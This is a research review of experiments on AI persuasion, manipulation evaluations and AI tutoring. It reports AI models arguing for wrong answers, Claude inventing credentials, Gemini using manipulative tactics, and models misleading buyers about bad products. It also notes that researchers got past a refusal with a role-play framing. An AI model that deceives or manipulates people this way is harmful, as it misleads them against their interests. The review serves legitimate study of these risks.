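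Compared with the control group, people gave an average of 21 pence more after talking with the AI and 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The difference between the two was 15 pence, with a 95 percent interval of 11 to 18 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The true ratio could be around two, or more than ten.

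The AI's advantage came more from larger gifts than from extra donors. It raised the share of people who gave by 6 percentage points compared with the canvassers, and its donors gave 13 pence more on average.

This is stronger evidence than a rating on a scale, because a polite answer now costs participants money. But it costs them at most £1, which they had only just received, while AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36 each. The experiment shows that AI can beat professional fundraisers at getting small gifts by text, but not that it would do so when asking for larger sums on a doorstep.

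### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect disappears within months.

| Persuader | Time since the conversation | Share of the original effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, on British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI models, on preference between Harris and Trump | More than a month | 34%, or 26% by a direct comparison of the groups |
| AI models in the contest with experts | 5–10 months | 14% (a fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points) |
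| Human persuaders in the same contest | 5–10 months | 5% (a fall from 7.3 to 0.4 points) |

The two figures for American voters come from different methods. The researchers got the 34 percent figure by checking how far each person's change right after the conversation predicted their change at the follow-up. This method is sensitive, but it also picks up lasting changes that the AI's arguments didn't cause. For example, someone might settle on a candidate because they spent several minutes thinking about the election.

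The direct comparison avoids this problem, but its result of 26 percent was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That isn't strong evidence that the effect had vanished. When Lin, Czarnek and colleagues simulated a wide range of studies with lasting effects, the direct comparison detected them only 41 percent of the time.

In the contest with experts, the AI's remaining effect was small but probably real (1.9 points, 95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

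If an effect lasts for months, it is unlikely that participants were only being polite. But the follow-ups can't show why part of the effect faded. Some people may have forgotten the arguments or heard better ones from the other side, and others may never have believed what they told the researchers. Even a short-lived effect can matter in an election if the conversation takes place the day before the vote.

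### Asking readers who argued better

An easier way to compare persuaders is to show their conversations to readers and ask who was more persuasive. However, this measures readers' judgments rather than whether anyone changed their mind. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that making people think more highly of a message doesn't necessarily change their attitudes.

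*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' opinions with a formal measure of who won the argument. The study's system, PERSUASIO, hosted 192 debates between 22 debaters. Thirteen were computer science students, and nine were AI configurations: GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each used alone, as a team of specialized agents, and as a team that could also look up examples.

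PERSUASIO allows six moves. A debater can make a claim, ask why, give a reason, ask a question, concede a point or retract one. The program keeps a list of everything each side has committed to. Suppose one debater claims that the state should pay for dental care, and the other asks why. The first might answer that untreated teeth lead to expensive hospital visits. The opponent can concede this point and keep debating, but loses if they accept the first debater's opening claim or retract their own. If neither side gives in before the limit on time or turns, the debate is a draw.

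Separately, 3,234 people compared pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater.

| | Readers' judgments | Formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Places taken by the nine AI configurations | 1–9 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11, 12, 13 and 14 |
| Average place of the AI configurations | 5 | 8 |
| Average place of the students | 16 | 14 |
| Highest-placed student | 10 | 1 |

Readers placed every AI configuration above every student. Under the formal rules, a student came first, and the readers' two favorite AI configurations fell to 13th and 14th place. Robinson and colleagues conclude that AI is better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically. But the AI configurations did better than the students on average under the formal rules too, and students filled the bottom eight places.

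The formal ranking is also a doubtful measure of logic. Each AI decided for itself whether it had conceded, so a model trained to be agreeable could lose an argument it should have won, and a student could avoid losing by never conceding. Many debaters never faced each other, and the researchers ran no significance tests, so several differences in rank could be due to chance.

The readers often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.188 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, so a typical reader could easily have preferred the student in any particular comparison. The overall ranking still has value because each debater's place rests on 882 individual judgments, enough to reveal even a slight preference. Readers on the left, in the center and on the right also produced similar rankings.

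All the debates were about a single topic, the role of government in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Some of the students said they weren't familiar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions, although they had to argue for both. A different topic or better-informed opponents could have changed both rankings. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model faced human experts in formal debates. Raters judged it the winner only 51.2 percent of the time, and it ranked sixth of 21 debaters. It scored higher than the humans on qualities such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on how convincing it was.

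## Experiments on what people do after being persuaded

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions as well as opinions by testing whether AI models could get people to sign real petitions. The two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, involved 14,779 British adults. Each experiment used eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the second experiment, to seek a signature without revealing that aim. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

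To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on the petition's website, agree to receive emails from the organization behind it and click a button. Anyone who gave up partway counted as not having signed.

| Action | Experiment | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 1 | 12.8 percentage points |
| Signing the petition | 2 | 19.7 percentage points |
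| Donating part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | 1 | £0.08, or 4.9 percent of the bonus |
| Clicking up to 100 times to earn the organization 3 pence per click | 1 | 2.3 clicks |
| Leaving the money with the organization instead of switching to another charity | 1 | 11.3 percentage points |
| Giving 25 pence of the researchers' money to the organization | 2 | 6.1 percentage points |

The effects on signing are at least as large as those of many face-to-face canvassing campaigns. They can't show that AI became more persuasive between the two experiments, because the models, instructions and some of the petitions changed.

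Persuasion had a smaller effect when the action took more effort or money. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effect in the first experiment was 12.8 for signing, 4.9 for donating and 2.3 for clicking. The clicking result is no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty is excluded.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the conversations that changed opinions the most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instructions) and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

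Correlations based on so few data points are imprecise. The standard formula gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 conditions and −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight strategies. The first experiment makes a very strong relationship unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one, and the second doesn't rule out even a fairly strong one. Random error also pulls such correlations toward zero. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so chance alone could move its measured effect on signing by about 2 points.

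These correlations compare conditions, not people. It could still be true that the individuals who changed their minds were also the likeliest to sign.

Participants' reports of how much they had learned are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. Opinions changed more in conditions where people reported learning more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. The experiments were large enough to detect a strong relationship, since they found one between reported learning and opinion change.

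In the second experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for gaining signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments added 20.6. A model that could choose among all the strategies added the most, 23.7 points. Its lead over planning could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that adapting to the person helped.

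The earlier finding that people respond to the number of factual claims may therefore apply to opinions but not to actions. A campaign that picked its chatbot by how much each one changed opinions could end up with one of the less effective chatbots for collecting signatures.

One likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions moved mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. Suppose people sign only if their support is at least 6 on a 7-point scale. An opponent who moves from 2 to 3 still won't sign. A supporter who starts at 6 may not have acted because nobody had asked, and can sign without any change of opinion. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilization.

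Supporters also have less room to move up the scale, but the researchers' checks suggest this doesn't explain the pattern. The split between supporters and others came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

### When the persuader argues for the wrong answer

Researchers can't tell from a signature whether signing left the person better off. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a quiz in which people earn money by following good advice and lose it by following bad advice.

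In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-option questions, which included trivia, trick questions and forecasts, such as whether gas prices would fall. One group chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each question, another with a human participant, and a third worked alone. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders could earn a bonus for success. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

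| Result | Claude | Human persuaders | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | – |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% | – |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

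(The rows don't match exactly because of the forecasts. There, the "right" answer for the persuader was the one that recent trends suggested, which could turn out to be wrong.)

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 46 percent of the time, but people working alone were wrong on 30 percent of questions. The 15-point drop in accuracy is therefore the better measure of harm, and it was about twice the drop that human persuaders caused.

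If a persuader argues for the right answer half of the time, quiz takers average about 69 percent accuracy with Claude and 70 percent with a human persuader, compared with 70 percent when working alone. Claude was clearly more persuasive than the human, but this did not improve overall accuracy because it persuaded people of wrong answers as well as right ones. If Claude had always argued for the right answer, the same skill would have raised accuracy by 12 points.

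In a follow-up with different questions, DeepSeek v3 raised people's accuracy by 8 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for the wrong one. Part of this imbalance arose because people working alone got 75 percent right, which left more room to fall than to rise.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also faded, starting at about 13 points and shrinking by about 1 point with each question. The decline was concentrated in questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed 60.5 percent of its later advice, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. There was no such difference with human persuaders. Some people apparently learned to distrust Claude, but they could learn this only from errors they recognized.

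Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and used more emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "completely," which the researchers' exploratory analysis links to its success. It also made up credentials, claiming to have studied the matter in a history of science class when it argued that Darwin had not sailed on the *Beagle*. Both models date from 2024, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than experts, so the results provide little evidence about how current models compare with skilled deceivers.

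### Measuring manipulation separately from its effect

The quiz separates good outcomes from bad ones but doesn't examine the persuader's methods. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues studied both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They measured the AI's propensity to use manipulative tactics, such as exaggerating a danger, separately from its efficacy, meaning whether people changed their minds or acted.

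The project consisted of nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, investing and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy, choose the riskier of two funds or prefer one of two sleep supplements. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

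The control group turned over six cards with arguments slanted toward one side and didn't talk with anyone. The comparison measures how much more effect a slanted conversation has than slanted reading, so it probably understates the AI's total effect. It also can't separate the effect of what the AI said from the effect of the attention that a conversation demands.

The percentages below come from the study's published counts. "Switched sides" covers only participants who initially opposed the view that the AI or the cards promoted.

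| Outcome | Cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investing: staked a bonus on their final plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus to try the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

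Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. When Gemini had instructions to manipulate investors, 327 switched and 175 didn't, so the odds of switching were 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 3.4, but the share of people who switched was less than twice as high with Gemini as with the cards.

The AI had its largest effects in investing, the only subject where the difference in money was statistically significant. But people staked the bonus on whichever plan they had ended up with, so the result may reflect confidence in their own decision rather than obedience to the AI.

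In health, the AI without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. The cards may have been unusually convincing, because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Results in one area therefore don't reliably predict results in another.

An LLM judge measured propensity by checking the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when they didn't. Making manipulation more than three times as frequent had almost no additional effect, and the difference between 49 and 46 percent could easily be due to chance.

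People were less likely to change their minds when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

The counts of tactics are also uncertain. The judge classified about 95 percent of clear examples correctly, but only 57 percent of harder ones. When simulated participants replaced people, the judge found manipulation in 64.5 percent of replies when Gemini was given manipulative instructions and 22.3 percent when it was not, more than twice the rates with real participants. A safety test that relied on simulated users would have made Gemini look much more manipulative than it was with people.

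Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in only 5 of 12. For example, Indian participants were more likely to sign a policy petition or pay for a supplement. However, these comparisons combine everyone in a country, including those who only read the cards, so they don't show that AI had a different effect on people in India.

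### No general ranking of manipulative models

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested whether manipulativeness is a stable trait that developers could measure once for each model. It used six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models haggled over a resource, argued for a false claim, shared money in a village, sold products and sat on a hiring committee. Their counterparts were other AI models or scripted buyers.

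The researchers ranked the models on each task, using the results from instructions that permitted manipulation. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, and it was negative for four of the ten pairs of tasks. The model that was most manipulative in the debate was the least manipulative in sales.

With only six models, the correlation for any single pair of tasks could easily be due to chance. The average of all ten correlations is more reliable, and it doesn't fit with a strong general tendency to manipulate. But the tasks also measure different things. The debate score measures efficacy, or how far the jurors' beliefs moved, while the sales score measures propensity by counting false and misleading statements. Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that efficacy and propensity can diverge even within one task, so some of the disagreement between rankings may come from mixing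 the two.

The conditions that made the models more manipulative also varied. In sales, they misled buyers more when the product was bad, so a developer who tested only with good products would miss most of the problem. In the village, where a model could keep its tokens and live off the others' contributions, the instructions mattered most.

### When a high score is a warning

Raising more money for Save the Children improves a chatbot's score on a donation benchmark, but the same ability counts against it in a safety test. OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, measures whether a model can persuade another model to hand over money for no particular cause.

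In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of request on people, along with hotel recommendations. In the comparison group for MakeMePay, 32.4 percent of people agreed to pay, while OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57 percent against an AI target. The human figure comes from only about 40 people, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The participants also knew they would not lose real money, so the rate would probably be even lower if real money were involved.

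Fan and colleagues also tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people act as a language model during its training. Across all three scenarios, the tutorial reduced people's odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. Persuasion succeeded less often for both the charity and the scam, so the tutorial seems to have made people harder to persuade in general rather than better at telling the two apart. Developers who try to make a model less persuasive face the same problem, since they may also weaken its appeals for legitimate causes.

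The leading companies have treated the danger differently in their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they monitor and how they respond to them. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion among its four risk categories. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories, which do not include persuasion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI instead handles persuasion through measures such as its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

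Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction, adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation as a misuse risk alongside cyberattacks and biological or other weapons. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation level exploratory. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, dates that version to April 2026 and criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little external accountability.

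Scoring what happens to the person would help distinguish useful persuasion from harmful persuasion, but it requires knowing what is good for them, which is easy in a quiz and much harder for a petition. Scoring the AI's tactics avoids this problem but can miss a one-sided sales pitch with no obvious manipulation. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy and investing studies, the AI influenced people almost as much when it wasn't told to manipulate them as when it was.

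A low score is ambiguous too, because the model may be unable to manipulate people or may be refusing to. In another of Zaman and colleagues' tests, hidden instructions encouraged the models to keep certain emails from the user. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never did so, even when the instructions permitted it. Refusal is good behavior, but it doesn't show what the model could do if someone got around the refusal. Liu and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mislead people by describing the quiz as a role-playing game that everyone had agreed to. Researchers need to use prompts like this when they test for dangerous abilities, but shouldn't use them when they test ordinary behavior.

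### Paid attention, small stakes and consent

Participants in the petition experiments earned about £12 an hour, and DeepMind's participants had to exchange at least five messages with the AI. Most people can close a campaign's chatbot after one message. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 1 percent of them complete the conversation. Even if the AI raises signing by 19.7 percentage points among those 10,000, it gains 1,970 more signatures, equal to about 0.2 percent of the people contacted. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right strategy.

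Some of the rules also kept people from checking claims as they usually could. Liu and colleagues prohibited web searches during the quiz. DeepMind's participants couldn't leave the browser window, because a search would have revealed that the charities were invented. Outside an experiment, a suspicious person can look up a charity or ask a friend.

The actions also required little time or money. Signing a petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted email, and the donations came out of small bonuses, as in the contest with professional canvassers. Researchers can't ethically test whether an AI could persuade someone to give up their savings, because a successful experiment would harm the participant.

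DeepMind's researchers limited the harm by inventing the charities, funds and supplements. An ethics committee led by independent academics supervised the studies. Afterward, participants watched a video explaining the deception and took a quiz to check that they had understood it. Using invented choices protects participants but works only if they believe the choices are real during the study. Fan and colleagues instead told participants in advance that the payments were simulated, which makes a "yes" less meaningful.

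The petition experiments were more realistic, which created a different ethical problem. Participants had consented to take part in a study, but the AI concealed its aim until the debriefing. By then, the signers' names and email addresses had gone to real campaigns, so the debriefing could correct any false beliefs but couldn't undo the signatures.

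## Experiments on whether students learn

Researchers have to infer learning, usually from test scores, whereas they can see directly whether someone signs a petition. Good ratings from learners, like those for the 2023 teaching agent of Hong and colleagues, aren't enough to show learning. Neither are gains by simulated students, which can mostly answer the questions already. The experiments below tested real students.

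### How to measure a gain

The raw learning gain is the score after the lesson minus the score before it. The normalized gain divides this by the room left for improvement:

normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

The two measures can rank tutors differently, as in this invented example.

| | Average score before | Average score after | Raw gain | Normalized gain |
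|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 20/60 = 0.33 |
| Tutor B | 80% | 92% | 12 points | 12/20 = 0.60 |

Tutor A's students improved by more questions, while tutor B's students closed a larger share of the gap to a perfect score. However, normalized gain is very sensitive to small changes near the top of the scale. A four-point drop from 96 to 92 percent gives a normalized gain of −1, while the same drop from 40 to 36 percent gives only −0.07.

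A better solution, if there is a control group, is to compare students who started at the same level. Suppose untutored students who score 40 percent on the first test typically score 48 on the second, partly because some of the low scores were bad luck. Those who start at 80 typically reach 82. Tutor A then added 12 points and tutor B added 10, so the two are much closer than either kind of gain suggests. In practice, researchers fit an equation to everyone's scores:

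score after = b₀ + b₁ × (score before) + b₂ × (score before)² + effect of tutoring + error

The squared term lets the relationship bend, for example because strong students run out of room to improve.

No adjustment helps if the test is too easy. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reviews 14 randomized trials. In one, with 77 medical interns, AI made no detectable difference to exam scores, but both groups scored close to the maximum, so the exam could hardly have shown one.

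The two tests also need different questions, since students might remember the old ones, but no two sets are equally hard. If test Q is 5 points easier than test P, students who take P first will seem to gain 5 points more than they did. To correct for this, researchers can have half of each group take Q first. Those students will seem to gain 5 points less than they did, so the errors cancel out in each group's average.

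Finally, students should take the second test without the AI. Ideally, they also take another test days or weeks later, because people forget much of what they can repeat right after a lesson.

### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring. The study, from the company Handshake AI, used questions modeled on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The analysis covers 2,383 people with a median age of 21, who received $50 per session regardless of how well they did.

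Each participant took a 27-question test in either math or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor, or educational videos unrelated to the GRE, and took a second test right afterward. About half took the two tests in the opposite order. Former GRE question writers wrote new questions, so they couldn't have been in the AI models' training data. Tutors knew what the student had gotten wrong on the first test but never saw the second.

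Each subject had 13 AI tutors, ranging from Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, to GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Their instructions were fairly short and left open what to teach. The nine human tutors for each subject had either written GRE questions professionally or taught the GRE for at least five years.

The table shows differences in learning gain, in percentage points, adjusted for the first test. The last two columns also adjust for which test came first, so they don't exactly match the difference between the first two.

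| Subject | AI tutoring compared with none | Human tutoring compared with none | AI compared with human tutoring | 90 percent interval for AI compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 6.86 | 6.27 | 0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 |
| Verbal | 5.47 | 7.52 | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 |
| Both | 6.15 | 7.04 | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 |

AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 points (95 percent interval 4.08 to 8.21), or about 1.7 more correct answers out of 27. This is roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the first-test scores, a respectable gain for one hour.

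The group without tutoring also improved, by 7.8 points. Reviewing their mistakes and knowing what to expect the second time probably helped. Without this control group, the researchers would have credited the AI with about 14 points instead of 6.

But the control group watched videos instead of practicing. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that the study therefore can't separate the benefit of talking with a tutor from the benefit of spending an hour on GRE problems. Students might have made part of the same gain by working through a book of exercises.

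### Testing the claim of equivalence

Northcutt and colleagues conclude that students preparing for the GRE learn as much from AI as from expert human tutors. They used an equivalence test because a small study can miss even a large difference, so showing that the difference of 0.58 points is statistically insignificant would not be enough. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin that they consider unimportant and check whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. This amounts to two tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out that the AI is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than the margin.

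The margin was 0.25 standard deviations of the learning gain, or 4.09 points. The interval from −2.18 to 1.03 lies well within this margin, so the AI passed (p = 0.015).

But 4.09 points is two thirds of the effect of AI tutoring. Human tutors added about 7 points, so an AI that added only 3 would still have been within the margin, though few students would call the two equivalent. Northcutt and colleagues reply that earlier studies of reading and of psychotherapy used similar margins, and that the result also holds for a stricter margin of 0.20 standard deviations, or about 3.3 points. The interval is more informative than either margin, and suggests that AI tutoring is unlikely to fall short of human tutoring by more than about 2.2 points, or 30 percent of the human tutors' effect.

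Even this may be too precise, because the study had few human tutors. Students who share a tutor don't provide independent evidence, and some tutors and students took part in both subjects. The 140 sessions with human tutors therefore form only seven clusters, one of which contains 102 sessions. The calculation has 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information is available to estimate the uncertainty.

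Northcutt and colleagues point out that their interval already allows for this. They also repeated the analysis without the 86 people who had completed both subjects, which raised the degrees of freedom to 7.44 and gave an interval of −1.62 to 1.52. Leaving out any one human tutor didn't change the conclusion either. They accept that the approximation is still uncertain with so few clusters.

A rough calculation that treats every session as independent gives an interval of about −2.7 to 1.5. Allowing for clusters normally widens an interval, but the published interval is narrower than this one, which can happen by chance when there are few clusters. The wider interval still fits inside both margins, so the overall result is the same with either interval.

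The verbal results did not establish that AI and human tutors were equivalent, because the interval extends beyond the verbal margin of 3.89 points. The interval also narrowly excludes zero, which suggests that human tutors were better. A direct test of whether the gap between human and AI tutors differed between math and verbal was inconclusive. In math, the main analysis established equivalence, but a simpler one that grouped students by tutor and didn't adjust for their scores on the first test did not.

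The researchers also excluded 186 AI sessions in which the student had barely participated, for instance by sending fewer than three messages, but had no such rule for human tutoring. This could make the AI look better than it was, since part of a tutor's job is to keep students interested. However, when they put 184 of these sessions back, the AI's deficit shrank from 0.58 to 0.43 points, so the rule doesn't seem to have helped the AI. None of the exclusion rules used the second test's score. But the published list of exclusions, which includes 173 incomplete sessions, isn't divided by type of tutoring, so readers can't tell whether more people gave up on one type than another.

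The human tutors taught by video call, so they could speak, share their screens and hear a student hesitate. The AI used typed chat, with a panel that supplied practice problems automatically. In the persuasion contest with expert debaters, by contrast, everyone had to type, which favored the AI. The tutoring comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two services, but it doesn't show which tutor would be better under the same conditions.

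An hour with Gemma cost less than 7 cents in computing, compared with $75 for a typical human tutor. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that Gemma was 918 times cheaper per point gained. That figure includes points people gained without any tutoring, but subtracting them only reduces the ratio to about 840. Gemma's equivalence with human tutors is much less certain than the price difference. The interval for that comparison runs from −3.93 to 1.75 points, and Gemma was one of 12 models that the researchers tested separately without correcting for the number of tests.

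The second test came immediately after the lesson, although real applicants often take the GRE weeks later. The researchers argue that AI improves so quickly that a long study would be out of date by publication. That is a reasonable argument against waiting a year, but they could still have given a test a week later.

### Good teaching on paper

Judging a tutor by its lesson plans or its messages would be much cheaper than testing hundreds of students. Northcutt and colleagues had 51 experienced GRE tutors make 2,028 comparisons, each between two AI-written lesson plans for the same student, without knowing which model had written which. They also used a program to search the tutoring conversations for six teaching behaviors, such as asking students to explain their reasoning or to attempt a problem early on.

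Both methods separated the models clearly, and both favored Anthropic's Claude models. But the three Claude Opus tutors ranked first, sixth and tenth of 12 by how much students learned. Across the 12 tutors, the published figures imply a rank correlation of about zero between the teaching behaviors and the learning gains. Human tutors displayed fewer of these behaviors than any AI, yet their students learned at least as much on average. The program may have missed some of the human tutors' behaviors in spoken conversation.

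This doesn't prove that asking for explanations is useless, because the tutors may not have differed in how much their students learned, leaving the ratings nothing to predict. The average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, about the spread that chance would produce if all 12 tutors were equally good, and a statistical test found no differences among them (p = 0.755). The experts and the program may have identified real differences in teaching whose effects are too small to show up after an hour.

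Giving the AI detailed advice on how to teach didn't consistently help either. In an early trial, students gained an average of 14.3 points when the AI had minimal instructions and 8.9 when it had long ones, which included letting students try a problem before giving hints. With two later models, students gained more when the AI had the long instructions. Each of these differences could have been due to chance.

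Northcutt and colleagues suggest that reply speed may matter more. In math, students whose tutor replied faster sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems learned more. But keen students would probably send more messages, solve more problems and learn more anyway. Across the 12 AI tutors, reply time had almost no correlation with learning. GPT-5.5 Pro took 31 seconds to reply, longer than any other model, and had the second-highest average gain.

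Even a clear benchmark ranking of tutors by message quality may therefore be a poor guide to which tutor students will learn most from. This supports Adak and colleagues' decision to treat good teaching practice as weaker evidence than measured learning.

### Doing better with help is not learning

An AI can improve a student's work without helping the student learn more. In one trial from the review by Contractor and Reyes, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program, some of them with an AI that could write code. During practice, the AI raised their performance by 1.67 standard deviations, enough to put the average student with AI ahead of about 95 percent of those without it. On an unaided test right afterward, students who had used the AI scored 61.3 percent and the others scored 62.9 percent.

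A week later, the students who had used the AI were ahead by 0.41 standard deviations on a code-modification task. That difference may be due to chance, and with so few students, the immediate test could also have missed a moderate benefit. But the results rule out a benefit anywhere near 1.67.

Help from an AI can also reduce learning. In a trial with 839 Turkish high school students, some used ordinary GPT-4 while practicing math and solved more practice problems. But on the exam, which they took without GPT-4, they scored 0.19 standard deviations below a control group that had never had it. Another group practiced with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and they scored about the same on the exam as the control group.

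*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes similar results from other studies. In experiments on math and reading, people who had briefly used AI gave up sooner and did worse once they no longer had it. Programmers who could use AI while learning an unfamiliar set of tools understood those tools less well afterward.

Contractor and Reyes nevertheless found that AI helped by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.29). Their 14 trials all compared students who had AI with students who didn't, and tested both groups unaided. The average may be somewhat too high, because the six largest estimates come from samples of fewer than 200 people. Small studies often produce extreme results by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish the encouraging ones.

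In their own experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them could use AI. That half scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on an unaided test right afterward, and 0.21 higher a week later (95 percent interval about −0.01 to 0.44).

Some students used forbidden help on the first of these tests, and those with access to AI were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit it. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody reported cheating on the later test, so its result is more trustworthy, though less precise.

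How students used the AI seemed to matter. Seven students had it do the work for them, and graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, when they had to write alone, their essays were slightly below the control group's. The 46 students who mainly asked for explanations submitted ordinary essays but did better on both tests. The first group was very small, and because students chose how to use the AI, the two groups may have differed from the start.

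Better evidence comes from six experiments in which researchers randomly varied how people used the same AI, for instance by making it withhold answers or requiring students to take notes. Four found that steering students toward learning raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and the other two found no benefit.

### AI tutors in schools

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and the math platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. They randomly assigned 91 students to get written hints after a wrong answer and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM.

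A human tutor read every message that LearnLM drafted and could edit it before the student saw it. The tutors approved 76.4 percent of the messages with no edits or with edits to only one or two characters, such as deleting an emoji.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right on the second try | First question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
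| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The measured advantage of tutoring also depends on what researchers test. Human tutors beat written hints by 26 points when students tried the same question again, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. Most of the immediate advantage came from helping students answer a question they had just discussed.

Students tutored by LearnLM scored 5.5 points higher on the next topic than students tutored by humans, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers calculate a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was better. This result is encouraging but far from certain, and it is based on a single multiple-choice question per topic.

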